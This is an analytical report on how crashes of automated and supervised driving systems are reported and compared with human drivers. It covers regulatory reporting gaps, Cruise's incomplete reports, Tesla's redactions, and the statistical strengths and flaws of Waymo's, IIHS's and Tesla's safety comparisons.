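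California had earlier tried to count failures short of a crash. Its Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing automated cars to report each year how far they had driven and how often the system had disengaged, either because the technology failed or because the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists and investors used the figures to rank companies by miles per disengagement. But companies could interpret the requirement differently. One might report nearly every takeover, while another might replay each one in simulation and leave it out if the software would have handled the situation. A company could also improve its figure by testing on quiet roads. In 2025 the department proposed replacing the disengagement reports with reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. These events are closer to what the public cares about, and companies have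 less room to decide which ones count.

At the federal level, NHTSA has separately begun to set performance requirements for automated driving. It plans to identify the skills an automated car should have and tests to measure them, and Morrison wants the rules finished before President Trump's term ends. The plan also includes metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes", according to OMB's list of forthcoming rules. NHTSA has not yet decided whether those metrics will cover failures such as blocked ambulances.

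### Crashes that companies never hear about

A company has to report only the crashes it knows about, and some companies know about far more of their crashes than others. Automated taxis carry many sensors and belong to monitored fleets. Cars with supervised systems mostly belong to private owners, and some of these cars send little or no data to the manufacturer. Unless the owner gets in touch, the manufacturer may never learn that the car crashed or that the system was on at the time.

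In a 2025 edition of its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA cautions readers about comparing companies because some manufacturers receive detailed data immediately after a crash, while others learn of it only when a customer complains days or weeks later. The agency adds that the reports should not be "assumed to be statistically representative of all crashes".

Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes over the same mileage. One learns of 90 because its cars transmit data, while the other learns of 30 because it relies on customers to report them. The first will look three times as dangerous, although both have obeyed the order. A company that improves its monitoring will also see its reported crash count rise.

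Driverless fleets record crashes thoroughly, which makes their cars look worse in comparisons with human drivers. A carmaker with poor telemetry may miss so many crashes that its supervised system looks better than it is.

Even in a car with good telemetry, a violent crash may destroy the equipment that transmits the data. According to Senator Markey's office, this has reportedly happened in several fatal Tesla crashes. The company must still file a report if it learns of the crash from the police or the news, and a fatal crash is likely to attract both. Reports are therefore probably more complete for deaths than for moderately serious crashes in private cars.

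Consumer Reports says many companies have drastically underreported their crashes, but gives no estimate of how many are missing. NHTSA looks for gaps by comparing company reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. Some of the 2026 commenters called for independent verification of what companies submit. The agency refused, partly because checking would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh. It publishes nearly everything as the companies wrote it, though it can investigate individual crashes afterwards.

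### What Cruise left out

The most serious known case of a company withholding facts from its reports began in San Francisco on the night of October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet under the car. She survived with severe injuries.

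Cruise employees met city, state and federal officials the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, more than 100 people at the company already knew about the dragging. Nobody brought it up in the meetings. The employees played a video of the crash and relied on it to show the dragging, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise told journalists about the human driver who had hit the woman first, but not about the dragging. Its first written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also omitted the dragging.

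California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned from another government agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian after hitting her in October 2023. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operation across the country and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with the state's utilities commission, which licenses driverless taxi services.

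In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine in return for a deferred prosecution. Quinn Emanuel had earlier blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but had not found that Cruise's leaders set out to deceive regulators. In December, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business.

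Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million, about 1% of the maximum that the order now allows for a series of violations. Losing its permits cost the company far more, but California could impose that penalty only because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate. Carmakers that sell supervised systems to private owners don't need such a permit, so they don't face the same penalty.

Cruise's omission of the dragging would not have changed a count of crashes, because the event is one crash in which an automated car struck a pedestrian either way. But the company's first account left out the part for which the software was most clearly responsible, and a reader of it would have put most of the blame on the human driver. Researchers who use written accounts to decide who caused a crash, or how serious it was, depend on companies to include such facts.

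### Tesla's 17 hidden accounts

The order also lets a company claim confidentiality for three items: the version of its driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA still sees them, but the public does not unless the agency rejects the claim.

Until May 2026, Tesla claimed confidentiality for the narrative of every crash of its robotaxis in Austin, Texas. No other operator of automated driving systems withheld all its narratives, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Tesla argued that competitors could use the information to judge its progress and that disclosure would harm it financially. It then refiled the reports with the narratives visible. They describe 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car.

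In eight of the 17 crashes, another road user hit the Tesla. In six of those, the Tesla was stopped, usually at a red light or a stop sign, when a pedicab, a motor scooter, a city bus or a car behind hit its mirror or bodywork. The most serious injury of the 17 crashes came in one of the other two, when a sport utility vehicle ran into the back of a Tesla moving forward at 2 mph and the safety monitor later sought hospital treatment. In eight more crashes, the Tesla hit an object or a parked vehicle, including a metal chain, an electricity pole and the hitch of a trailer. The remaining crash involved a dog, which ran off afterwards.

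In two of the crashes with objects, a remote employee was driving. Both times the car had stopped and the safety monitor had asked for help. One remote driver took the car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and the other drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that remote staff at other companies typically advise the software and do not drive the car.

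Electrek concludes that most of the 17 crashes were not the automated system's fault. Other road users and the dog account for nine, and the two remote drivers for two more. But Tesla's software had got stuck and needed rescuing before both of the remote drivers' crashes, and a passenger has no reason to care whether the software or a distant employee steers into the fence. A comparison between the taxi service and ordinary drivers should count both crashes against the service, though a study of the software alone could fairly put them in a separate category.

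All 17 crashes also happened after the June 2025 amendment took effect. Tesla would not normally have had to report any further crashes in which another driver hit a robotaxi and caused $1,000 of damage or less. The even split between hitting and being hit may therefore make the cars look more at fault than they were.

Hiding its accounts of the crashes probably did Tesla little good. For nearly a year, outsiders could see that its robotaxis had crashed but not that other people had caused about half the crashes, so critics could assume the robotaxis were to blame. The secrecy did keep the two remote-driving crashes out of public view. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office wrote that Tesla was still the only company that regularly redacted details of crashes involving its supervised system, and asked NHTSA why it allowed this.

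## Driverless taxis compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes more about its crashes and mileage than other operators of driverless cars, so most of the evidence comparing such cars with human drivers concerns Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than people would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. An outside study by IIHS, which covered a wider range of crashes over fewer miles, put the reduction at 68%. Waymo's cars still have fewer injury crashes after any plausible correction to the crash data for human drivers. For minor crashes, the result depends on which human data an analyst uses, and Waymo has not driven far enough to show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes.

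### How Waymo matches the two records

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA, and it builds its human benchmark from police files and official mileage estimates. Police files omit many minor crashes, so Waymo bases its main results on outcomes that both sets of records capture fairly well. Companies had to report all of these outcomes before and after the June 2025 amendment, which Waymo (2025) flagged in its release notes that September. Crashes count regardless of who was at fault, and injuries count whether the person was in the Waymo, in another car or on foot.

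| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo (or in the human driver's own car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

At these rates, Waymo had about 183 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, compared with 1,024 expected for human drivers, and three serious ones, compared with 58.

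All the rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, they have had one crash in 200 miles between them, but each of them crashed after 100. A Waymo that crashes after 100 miles has done as well as they did, but would look twice as bad compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. For the same reason, the American rate per million miles is 3.3 when counting crashed vehicles and 1.9 when counting crashes.

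Waymo's taxis also spend much of their time in busy districts, where people crash more. To allow for this, Waymo uses a method that Chen and colleagues described in 2024. An analyst divides the city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the miles Waymo drove there. In an invented city, people have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving downtown, their citywide rate is 3.2. A taxi fleet that does three fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 5.6. If the fleet had 3 crashes per million miles, its rate would be 6% below the citywide rate and 46% below the weighted benchmark.

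In practice, the weighting changes the benchmarks much less than that. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) used unweighted citywide injury benchmarks of 1.81 per million miles for Phoenix, 5.82 for San Francisco and 2.26 for Los Angeles. Waymo's current weighted figures are 8% to 15% higher, at 1.95, 6.71 and 2.49, and newer crash data may account for part of the rise. Waymo publishes the mileage and crash counts for each small area, so outsiders can redo the calculation.

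The comparison leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven few miles. It also leaves out crashes in which a Waymo was parked in a proper parking space, because police files do not count parked cars as crashed vehicles. No one was hurt in a crash involving a parked Waymo in the first 7.1 million miles, so including those crashes would not have changed the injury result.

Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. Police records leave out untouched vehicles too, so the two counts are consistent, but the exclusion omits a kind of harm that automated cars may be especially likely to cause. There were two such crashes in the first 7.1 million miles. In one, a fire engine edging around a stopped Waymo allegedly hit another waiting vehicle. In the other, two human-driven cars collided while following a Waymo. Two crashes are too few to change the overall result, and nobody knows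 how often human drivers cause collisions in which their own cars aren't touched.

The rule for serious injuries probably favours Waymo a little. A human crash counts as serious if the police coded anyone in it as incapacitated or killed. A Waymo crash has to meet an extra condition, because Waymo requests the police report only if its own filing with NHTSA already lists an alleged serious injury or death. It then counts the crash if the police gave someone one of those codes. Since police at the roadside often code people with minor injuries as incapacitated, the human count probably includes some crashes that Waymo's procedure would have screened out. But even if Waymo had missed as many serious crashes as it counted, its total would be six, against 58 for human drivers, which is still a reduction of about 90%.

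### How much the injury result depends on the benchmark

Waymo raises its human injury benchmark to account for the 32% of injury crashes that it assumes are missing from police files. Without this adjustment, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to about 74%. This comparison is harsh on Waymo because it treats the police files as complete while still counting nearly every injury that anyone alleges after a crash with a Waymo. The 32% figure is uncertain, but only about eight percentage points of Waymo's advantage depend on it.

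The adjustment hardly changes Waymo's headline percentage, but it has a larger effect on the absolute numbers. In a September 2026 post, Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes, which is the 1,024 expected of human drivers minus its own 183. Without the adjustment, the expected number would be about 696 and the number prevented would be 513, or 39% fewer.

San Francisco also has a large influence on the total. Waymo did only 30% of its driving there, but the city accounts for 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, because their injury rate is so high there (6.71 per million miles, against 2.49 in Los Angeles). In the other four cities the reduction is 73%, and without the underreporting adjustment it is still large, at about 60%.

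The gains differ by crash type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) sorted crashes into 11 types, for which Waymo now publishes results. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles where people would have had 404. In front-to-rear crashes, it had 88 where people would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. Those 88 make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. One explanation is that a car has few ways to stop another driver from hitting it from behind, and the IIHS data fit this. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

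### A single crash in the early data

A single event could noticeably change the early results. Kusano and colleagues reported an 85% reduction in injury crashes in one version of their paper on Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, and an 80% reduction in the October 2024 version. Both versions used the same mileage and human benchmark.

The two versions differ by one crash in Phoenix. Waymo entered the injury severity as "Unknown" on the federal form, although it wrote in its account of the crash that someone had gone to hospital. The earlier version counted three injury crashes and left this one out, despite a stated rule of counting every crash not marked "No Injuries Reported". The later version included it, for a total of four. Waymo's rate rose from about 0.4 to about 0.6 per million miles, compared with a human rate of 2.80, and the result for Phoenix alone was no longer statistically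 significant.

Waymo's own researchers made the correction, which was unfavorable to the company. Its current rules count a crash with "Unknown" severity as an injury crash if the narrative mentions injuries. With 183 injury crashes recorded, adding or removing one now changes the result by about a tenth of a percentage point. But routinely entering "Unknown" could still hide injuries from anyone who relied on the severity field alone.

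### The insurance institute's count

Teoh and colleagues classified crashes themselves instead of relying on Waymo's classification of its own. They started with the federal reports that Cruise, Waymo, Zoox and other companies filed from 2021 to 2024, and removed hundreds of duplicates. They then dropped about a quarter of the remaining incidents because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. Of the 736 crashes left, they judged 22% reportable to the police. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not enough.

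The study counted 89 crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all other companies. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the study's crash rate covers Waymo alone. In 64 of Waymo's 89 crashes, the car had no human driver. Over about 50 million driverless miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Collision Repair Mag reports that the human rate comes from 900,509 police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding motorways. IIHS describes these as crash involvements, which suggests that the study correctly counted vehicles. The human rate also fits Waymo's own figures for police-reported crashed vehicles, which in 2022 ranged from 3.4 per million miles in Los Angeles to 5.9 in San Francisco.

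Waymo's overall rate was therefore 68% lower. It had 81% fewer injury crashes and 85% fewer crashes involving no other vehicle. The results by city vary more than Waymo's own:

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
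| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |
| All cities studied | 68% lower | 82% lower |

The Austin figure means very little because Waymo drove only about 555,000 miles there during the study. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at the four-city rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin.

At 4.06 crashes per million miles, people would have had about 203 crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo had 64 reportable crashes, so the true number would have to be 3.2 times as high for its overall advantage to disappear. Chance cannot explain a gap that size. With 64 crashes observed, the usual 95% margin runs from about 49 to 82, which would put the reduction between 60% and 76%.

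Biased judgement is a more serious worry, because the researchers excluded most of the crashes they read. If driverless Waymos had the same share of all 736 crashes as of the reportable ones, they would have had about 296 crashes in total. Counting all of them would make Waymo look 46% worse than people, so the result depends on the sorting. But the researchers would have had to call about 69% of Waymo's crashes reportable to reach 203, the number that would match human drivers. They may even have been too strict with Waymo, since many drivers do not report crashes that a reasonable person would report.

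The study still depended on Waymo for mileage figures and crash descriptions. It also took a great deal of reading, and Teoh and colleagues call the method unsustainable as the fleets grow. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present data collection system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a ...".

### Why San Francisco comes out so differently

The gap between 35% and 90% is partly due to IIHS counting every crash worth reporting to the police, including those that only damaged property, while Waymo's figure covers injuries. Waymo's data also run 18 months longer. But these differences apply in every city, and in Phoenix and Los Angeles the two sources agree to within a few points.

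Waymo's location weighting does not explain much either. IIHS describes no such weighting in its account of the study. Raising the IIHS benchmark for San Francisco by 15%, the difference between Waymo's old and new injury benchmarks there, would increase the reduction only from 35% to about 43%.

Gaps in the city's police data probably matter more. California requires police to send only injury crashes to the state database, and Kusano and colleagues warn that police departments may therefore differ in how they report other crashes. Their 2022 benchmark figures fit this: 29% of the crashed vehicles in Phoenix police files had been in a crash that injured somebody, compared with 45% in Los Angeles and 68% in San Francisco. Either San Francisco's crashes are far more likely to hurt people, or its files omit many crashes in which nobody was hurt.

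Waymo's own crashes suggest that police records miss minor crashes. Excluding parked cars, police took or offered a report for 12 of Waymo's 33 crashes in Phoenix during its first few million miles, but only 3 of 29 in San Francisco. The crashes were about equally severe in the two cities, with roughly half in each involving a speed change of more than 1 mph. IIHS's researchers applied the same standard of reportability everywhere, so their Waymo count would not have fallen in San Francisco as the human count apparently did.

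If San Francisco's files had the same mix of injury and damage-only crashes as those of Los Angeles, the human rate would be about 8.8 per million miles instead of 5.9, and IIHS's 35% would become 57%. With Phoenix's mix it would become 72%. These corrections are rough. The 35% is probably too low, but 72% is probably too generous to Waymo, because San Francisco is dense and full of pedestrians and its true share of injury crashes may well be higher than Phoenix's.

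### Minor crashes have no settled answer

In a 2024 conference paper, the robotics researcher Missy Cummings reached the opposite conclusion from Waymo's. Kusano and colleagues say she compared all the crashes Waymo had reported in California with a national rate of police-reported crashes, and found Waymo's rate four times as high. They object that the two records have different reporting thresholds. Their own data show how much the result can depend on which record is used. Every row of this table covers the same 1.76 million driverless miles in San Francisco, up to October 2023, with rates given per million miles.

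| Waymo crashes counted | Human record used | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with damage or injury | Police files, whole country | 16.5 | 4.1 | 4 times as high |
| All with damage or injury | Police files, San Francisco | 16.5 | 5.9 | 2.8 times as high |
| All with damage or injury | San Francisco police files, raised for unreported crashes | 16.5 | 10.5 | 57% higher |
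| Only those with a speed change of 1 mph or more | San Francisco police files, raised for unreported crashes | 8.0 | 10.5 | 24% lower |
| Only those with a police report | Police files, San Francisco | 1.7 | 5.9 | 71% lower |
| All, including parked Waymos | Ride-hailing cars fitted with sensors | 19.4 | 64.9 | 70% lower |

Cummings' comparison is the least defensible, because it uses a national human rate as well as mismatched thresholds. But the last row is flawed in Waymo's favour, because the researchers who fitted ride-hailing cars with sensors also counted some events that did no damage, such as hitting a kerb, which Waymo did not have to report. Cruise used the same benchmark in 2023 to report a 65% reduction over its first million driverless miles.

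The fairest comparison here uses police-reported crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, but Waymo had only three such crashes, and the margin of error runs from a 5% to a 95% reduction. Kusano and colleagues say that a cautious reader should draw no conclusion about minor crashes until there is a better benchmark. That seems right, and the same caution applies to claims that driverless taxis have more minor crashes than people do.

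### What insurance claims add

Liability claims are a record that neither the operator nor the police control. When a driver damages someone's car or injures them, the victim can claim against the driver's insurance, and has much the same reason to do so if the driver was a computer. The share of crashes recorded should therefore differ less between human drivers and driverless taxis than it does when a company's sensor logs are compared with police files.

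The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims from 3.8 million driverless miles. They counted only claims that insurers had paid or were likely to pay, so the count roughly measures responsibility as well as harm. They compared these with claims against human drivers in the postcodes where Waymo operated. Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims per mile than human drivers, and no bodily injury claims.

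Zero claims over such a short distance could partly be luck. A second study, over 25 million miles, found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Some of that difference could come from Waymo's cars being newer than most and having better safety equipment, so the study also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

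The two records are not perfectly alike. People may be quicker to claim against a rich company than against a neighbour, who might offer cash for a scratched door, but Waymo's cameras may help it defeat claims that an ordinary driver would pay. Nobody has measured either effect. At least three of the first study's six authors worked for Waymo, so that study is not independent, unlike IIHS's. Even so, unequal crash reporting is unlikely to explain Waymo's advantage, because the advantage is just as large in claims, which do not depend on crash reports.

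### Other objections to the comparison

Kusano and all the co-authors worked for Waymo when they wrote the studies. They used some information that outsiders cannot see, including sensor data to decide whether a car was properly parked and internal records to decide whether police had taken a report. But Waymo publishes the federal report number of every crash it includes, so others can check the classification, and IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%. The mileage is harder for outsiders to check. If Waymo had overstated its miles by a tenth, its true injury rate would be about 0.74 per million miles, still 80% below the human benchmark.

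Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers, which makes it easier to beat, but excluding them would probably leave most of the gap. If alcohol caused a third of injury crashes, as it does of road deaths, removing those crashes would lower the benchmark to about 2.5 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 73% lower. To match Waymo, a careful driver would need less than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. Some people may manage that, but nobody has good data on how many.

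Driverless taxis should be compared with human taxi drivers. Professional drivers know the streets and spend all day in traffic, so they may be better or worse drivers than the general public. Waymo says that no public source covers their crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. The available figures differ widely. Kusano and colleagues cite a California figure of 15.5 crashes per million miles for human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco in 2020, less than a quarter of the rate from the cars fitted with sensors. Waymo's rate over roughly its first million miles was only 9% lower than the California figure, and that distance is too short for a firm conclusion. The state also did not clearly define which crashes ride-hailing companies had to report. There is no comparison with taxi drivers for injuries.

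When a Waymo encounters a confusing situation, it can request information from a remote human agent. The crash totals include any crash that happens after such help, so the comparison of the taxi service with human drivers is fair. But the result shouldn't be presented as the record of software working alone. A city deciding whether to allow the taxis needs to know how the whole service performs, while anyone predicting how many human jobs will disappear should count the agents.

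*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has no occupants who could be injured, while a human-driven car always has at least one. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries outside the car, and that its airbags open whether or not anyone is on board. The airbag result is a good answer because it shows the same 82% reduction as the injury result.

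Empty miles raise another problem that the airbag figures do not solve, because a taxi's trip to collect a passenger is extra driving if the passenger would otherwise have driven their own car. If half of Waymo's miles everywhere were empty and all its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves by the same routes, people would have had about 512 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's 183 would be 64% fewer. This is close to a worst case, because many passengers would have taken a human-driven taxi, which also travels empty between fares. Waymo says that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, but this understates its result. At its current injury rate, it could drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased.

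**Waymo has driven too few miles to compare deaths.** Waymo accepts this and publishes no separate result for fatal crashes. At the national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to only about three deaths. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, unless Waymo's rare severe crashes are unusually deadly. Waymo's researchers also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation built from human crashes cannot include fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

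Waymo pools all its driverless miles, from several vehicle models and many software releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. Researchers did the same when they evaluated airbags and stability control. But software can change overnight, and a pooled rate is slow to show the effect. If a faulty release doubled the injury rate for 10 million miles, it would add about seven injury crashes, and the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.70 per million miles. Waymo therefore has to catch such a fault in the tests it runs on each release before using it on the road.

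## Supervised driving systems compared with the average driver

Tesla sells a supervised driving system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner watches the road. In July 2025 its finance chief called a car using FSD ten times safer. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic's blog post (Motorhead, 2026), reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. These claims are harder to test than Waymo's because a person in the car corrects the software and decides when to switch it on. Tesla's comparison with the average American driver exaggerates the benefit several times over. Its comparison with manually driven Teslas is much better. On similar roads, cars using FSD had about half as many airbag crashes per mile, but nobody knows how much of that difference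 is due to the software. Some reports about Tesla's robotaxis make the cars look far worse than the data can show.

### The driver's share of the result

Suppose the software makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and attentive drivers correct 99 of them in time. The record shows one crash. If the drivers are slightly less attentive and correct only 98, the crash rate doubles although the software is the same. With no driver, there could be 100 crashes. A low crash rate may therefore come from good software or good supervision, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out.

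Former Tesla employees who labelled video from customers' cars told Reuters (2026) about clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise pedestrians in a crosswalk. A count of collisions leaves out failures that the driver corrects in time. The employees saw only the clips managers assigned them, so their accounts can't show how often this happens. The reporters did not see the videos.

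Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, attributes the company's low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over and to the system that monitors the driver's attention. Yet in November 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, showed shareholders a chart of Tesla's claimed 85% reduction in crashes and told them that the company would probably soon let drivers text at the wheel. Six months later it still had not done so. The crash rates came from drivers who had to watch the road, so they cannot show what would happen if drivers stopped watching.

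Tesla's figures on automatic emergency braking give a hint of how much the supervising driver contributes. Tesla trains its European test drivers to intervene as little as possible. On local roads, their cars' emergency brakes activated 683 times per million miles with FSD on, compared with 654 times for European customers driving by hand. North American customers can intervene whenever they like, and their rate on local roads was 84% lower with FSD than when they drove by hand. Customers' interventions may therefore account for much of that reduction. The evidence is thin, because the test drivers' rate comes from 37 activations in 54,000 miles, and Tesla also cites a change of software version as a cause. On every other type of European road, the test cars had at least 70% fewer activations than hand-driven ones.

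### How Tesla calculates the American average

Tesla counts a major collision when a crash sets off an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset, such as an explosive seat-belt tensioner. For human drivers, it uses a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow, and divides the national mileage by the estimated number of vehicles in such crashes. In February 2026 this gave nearly 5 million major collisions in about 3.3 trillion miles, or one every 660,000 miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

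Many crashes that disable a car never set off an airbag. If a human-driven car breaks a wheel against a kerb and has to be towed, the crash is included in Tesla's figure for human drivers, but the same crash in a Tesla using FSD doesn't count as a major collision. Tesla also describes the human figure as the total number of vehicles involved, which would include a car that drove away from a crash in which only the other car was towed.

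Tesla defends its choice of the towed-vehicle sample by comparing it with two other federal sources. One covers only fatal crashes, and the other is a broad sample of police reports in which 71.7% of crashes damaged only property. The towed-vehicle sample is the closest of the three in severity, but it also records which crashes involved airbags. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, used that information for Reuters to limit the comparison to airbag crashes on both sides. The tenfold advantage fell to about threefold, and two other researchers checked the calculation. Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer, because Tesla's method has other flaws. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers whom Reuters consulted called the statistics misleading marketing.

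The tenfold figure was also weak because it included miles driven with Autopilot, a simpler Tesla system meant for motorways, where cars crash less often per mile. In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation, and the claim fell to seven times. Tesla still compared airbag crashes with towed vehicles.

Dividing by three may overcorrect, because it would put the average American vehicle at one airbag crash per 2 million miles, while newer Teslas driven by hand have one major collision per 2.2 million. Newer cars should beat the average by more than that. Hand-driven Teslas could look worse than they are because Tesla's count includes crashes that set off only a seat-belt tensioner, and the federal sample leaves out crashes that police never recorded. Alternatively, Tesla's drivers may be no safer than average despite their newer cars. The engineer Phil Koopman notes in *New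 Tesla FSD safety data* that insurance records for Teslas are unremarkable, but he also says Tesla's drivers may be better than average.

Vehicle age complicates the comparison because the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Koopman told Reuters. Tesla's own data support this. The table shows the company's figures for major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025.

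| Road type | Older Teslas without active safety features, by hand | Newer Teslas, by hand | Newer Teslas using FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Arterial road | 1.39 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Urban collector | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Local road | 2.06 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

People drove the cars in both of the first two columns, but the older cars had two to three times as many major collisions. The older group had only 189 collisions, and its owners may drive differently, but newer safety equipment such as automatic emergency braking probably explains much of the gap. Any new car with such equipment would compare well with the American average.

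### Baselines borrowed from Tesla's own drivers

Tesla also claims fewer minor collisions than the American average, although the federal data contain no matching count. Tesla defines a minor collision as one that changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds without setting off a restraint. Police do not measure this, so Tesla estimates the American minor-collision rate by multiplying the American major-collision rate by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its hand-driven cars.

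In 2025, newer hand-driven Teslas had 38,616 minor collisions and 12,668 major ones, a ratio of about three to one. If average drivers have a major collision every 660,000 miles, the same ratio implies a minor one about every 216,000 miles. This minor-collision rate is calculated from the major-collision rate rather than observed, so if the major rate is three times too high, the minor rate will be too. Tesla's "7x fewer" minor collisions therefore do not independently confirm its "7x fewer" major ones.

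Tesla uses the pattern of its own cars to split the American average into motorway and other driving. It argues that its fleet is reasonably representative because it has more than three million vehicles spread across every state. The fleet may be representative in where it is driven, but it is less likely to be in how severely it crashes, because many older American cars lack automatic braking, which can turn a major collision into a minor one.

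### Crashes missing from Tesla's count

Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, while the federal reporting order uses a 30-second window. Tesla says its window allows for the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and take control. Suppose FSD drifts towards oncoming traffic, and the driver takes over, swerves, loses control and hits a barrier eight seconds after the takeover. Tesla would presumably record that as a manual-driving crash, which would improve FSD's figures and worsen those for manual driving.

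Federal reports offer a rough check on how many crashes the shorter, five-second window misses. Motorhead's growth figures imply about 350 airbag crashes involving Tesla's supervised systems in the first nine months of 2025. In the same months, Tesla counted 322 major collisions with FSD on its newest hardware in North America. The federal total also covers Autopilot and older hardware, so it should be much larger than Tesla's count if the window missed hundreds of crashes. This check works only if Tesla's federal reports are complete, and Koopman says NHTSA has been investigating whether they are.

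Tesla's count also omits some crashes that destroy the car's transmitter, while police files include nearly all fatal crashes. This favours FSD in a comparison with the American average. The omission matters less when Tesla compares FSD with manually driven Teslas, because crashes can destroy their transmitters too.

### The same cars driven by hand

Tesla's best reply to its critics is that the most direct comparison is between its cars with FSD on and its cars driven by hand. Both groups have the same sensors and are held to the same definition of a collision, which avoids the problem with tows and much of the problem with age.

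Tesla's supervised driving system, FSD, has a much smaller advantage over newer Teslas driven by hand than over the American average. For motorways, Tesla's November 2025 report gave one major collision per 1.5 million miles for the American average, 5 million for newer Teslas driven by hand and 8.9 million for FSD. Koopman calculates that FSD is 5.9 times better than the average but only 1.8 times better than the newer Teslas driven by hand. Even without FSD, those cars were 3.3 times better than Tesla's figure for the American average.

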